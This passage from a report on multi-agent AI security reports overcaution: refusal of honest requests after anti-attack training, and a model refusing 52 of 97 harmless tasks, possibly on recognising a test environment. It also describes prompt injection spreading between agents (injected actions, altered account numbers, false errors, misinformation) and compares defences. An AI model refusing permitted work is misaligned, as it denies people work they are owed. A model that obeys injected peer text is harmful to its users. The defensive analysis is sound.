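Model developers could also train agents to be more careful with one another's messages. They already train models to rank a developer's instructions above text from a tool, but training on messages from other agents would need more varied examples. It must reward a contractor agent both for carrying out its orchestrator's legitimate orders and for refusing orders that exceed the task. The agent should also learn to treat a peer's report as a claim to check, not as an instruction.

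Such training needs no change to the agents' software and, unlike CaMeL, works in an open discussion. But it only makes bad behaviour less likely, and it may not carry over to new attacks, as GPT-5.2's weakness against forged data suggests.

Training agents to resist malicious requests could also make them refuse honest ones. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 requests between agents are malicious, and training lowers the share of malicious requests that agents obey from 80% to 10%. That prevents seven attacks, but if the training also makes agents refuse 3% of honest requests, they turn down about 300. The chance that an honest task is refused also grows with each handover in a delegation chain. With five handovers and a 3% chance of refusal at each, about 14% of honest tasks would be refused at some point.

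These rates are invented, because no published study appears to have measured how training against malicious peers affects honest cooperation. Tests of multi-CaMeL hint that the loss of cooperation could be large. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised an environment built for testing attacks. That count must include partial refusals or runs with CaMeL, since the model completed about 67 of the 97 tasks without it. The refusals weren't specifically about messages from other agents, but they suggest that a model suspicious of its surroundings can reject a lot of ordinary work.

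A model that refused every request would score perfectly on a test made up only of malicious ones. To measure whether the training also makes a model refuse more honest requests, researchers would have to send it the same honest requests before and after the training, including urgent or unusual ones that resemble attacks.

### What OWASP asks for

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Two of the ten risks directly concern how agents rely on one another: abuse of identities and privileges, and insecure communication between agents. The usual remedies are to give each agent its own identity with narrow, short-lived permissions, and to authenticate messages between agents and protect them from tampering.

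These measures would stop an attacker from posing as the planner or changing its order on the way to the booker. They would not stop the card-check attack, in which every agent is genuine and every message arrives as its sender wrote it. Companies still need them as a basis for designs such as multi-CaMeL, which must identify the messages that come from a parent agent.

Nguyen and colleagues used a three-point scale to score 16 security frameworks against their catalogue of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The guidance of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the Top 10, came first with 65.3%. If 3 is the top score, this corresponds to an average of 1.96, just short of the minimum of 2 that they expected. It doesn't necessarily mean that the guidance covers two thirds of the threats.

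### Attacks and defences compared

Security engineers usually combine defences, and Chu offers a formal argument for doing so. He divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to governance, and argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. Many attacks on groups of agents span more than one layer. The card-check attack begins as text on a web page and ends as a payment, so a rule limiting who can be paid can stop it even if every earlier detector missed it.

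Defences that limit actions cannot stop an attack that aims only to make agents believe something false, because it involves no forbidden payment or call. Developers then have to rely on detectors and training, which offer weaker guarantees.

| Attack | Defence | What it stops | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text adds an action | Separate planner and reader, as in CaMeL | Calls that aren't in the program | Choices between planned paths, false values | 13 points of task completion on two strong models, 22 on average over five |
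| Outside text changes a value, such as an account number | CaMeL's rules on data sources | Untrusted values in restricted calls | Missing rules, influence the interpreter overlooks | Blocked 26 of 97 harmless tasks in one test |
| Outside text becomes an instruction to another agent | Multi-CaMeL | Untrusted text in a parent's instructions | Forums, shared memory and other systems without a tree structure | About 1 to 3 points more than CaMeL alone |
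| A false error changes which agent acts next | Permitted-call graph | Calls outside the graph | Harmful requests on permitted paths, graphs that are too loose | Work to define the graph, less freedom in unfamiliar tasks |
| A compromised agent sends disruptive or faulty messages | A-Trust | 77% to 90% of malicious messages in tests on older models | Plausible false facts, agents that lie only some of the time | 0.4 seconds per message, up to 10% of messages flagged without an attack |
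| Misinformation spreads through a group | G-Safeguard | Much of the spread after the first round | Early damage, messages that resemble honest ones | Labelled training data, loss of any honest agent it cuts off |
| A peer asks for something harmful | Training against malicious peers | Requests similar to the training examples | New kinds of attack, convincing lies | Refused honest requests, at a rate nobody has measured |
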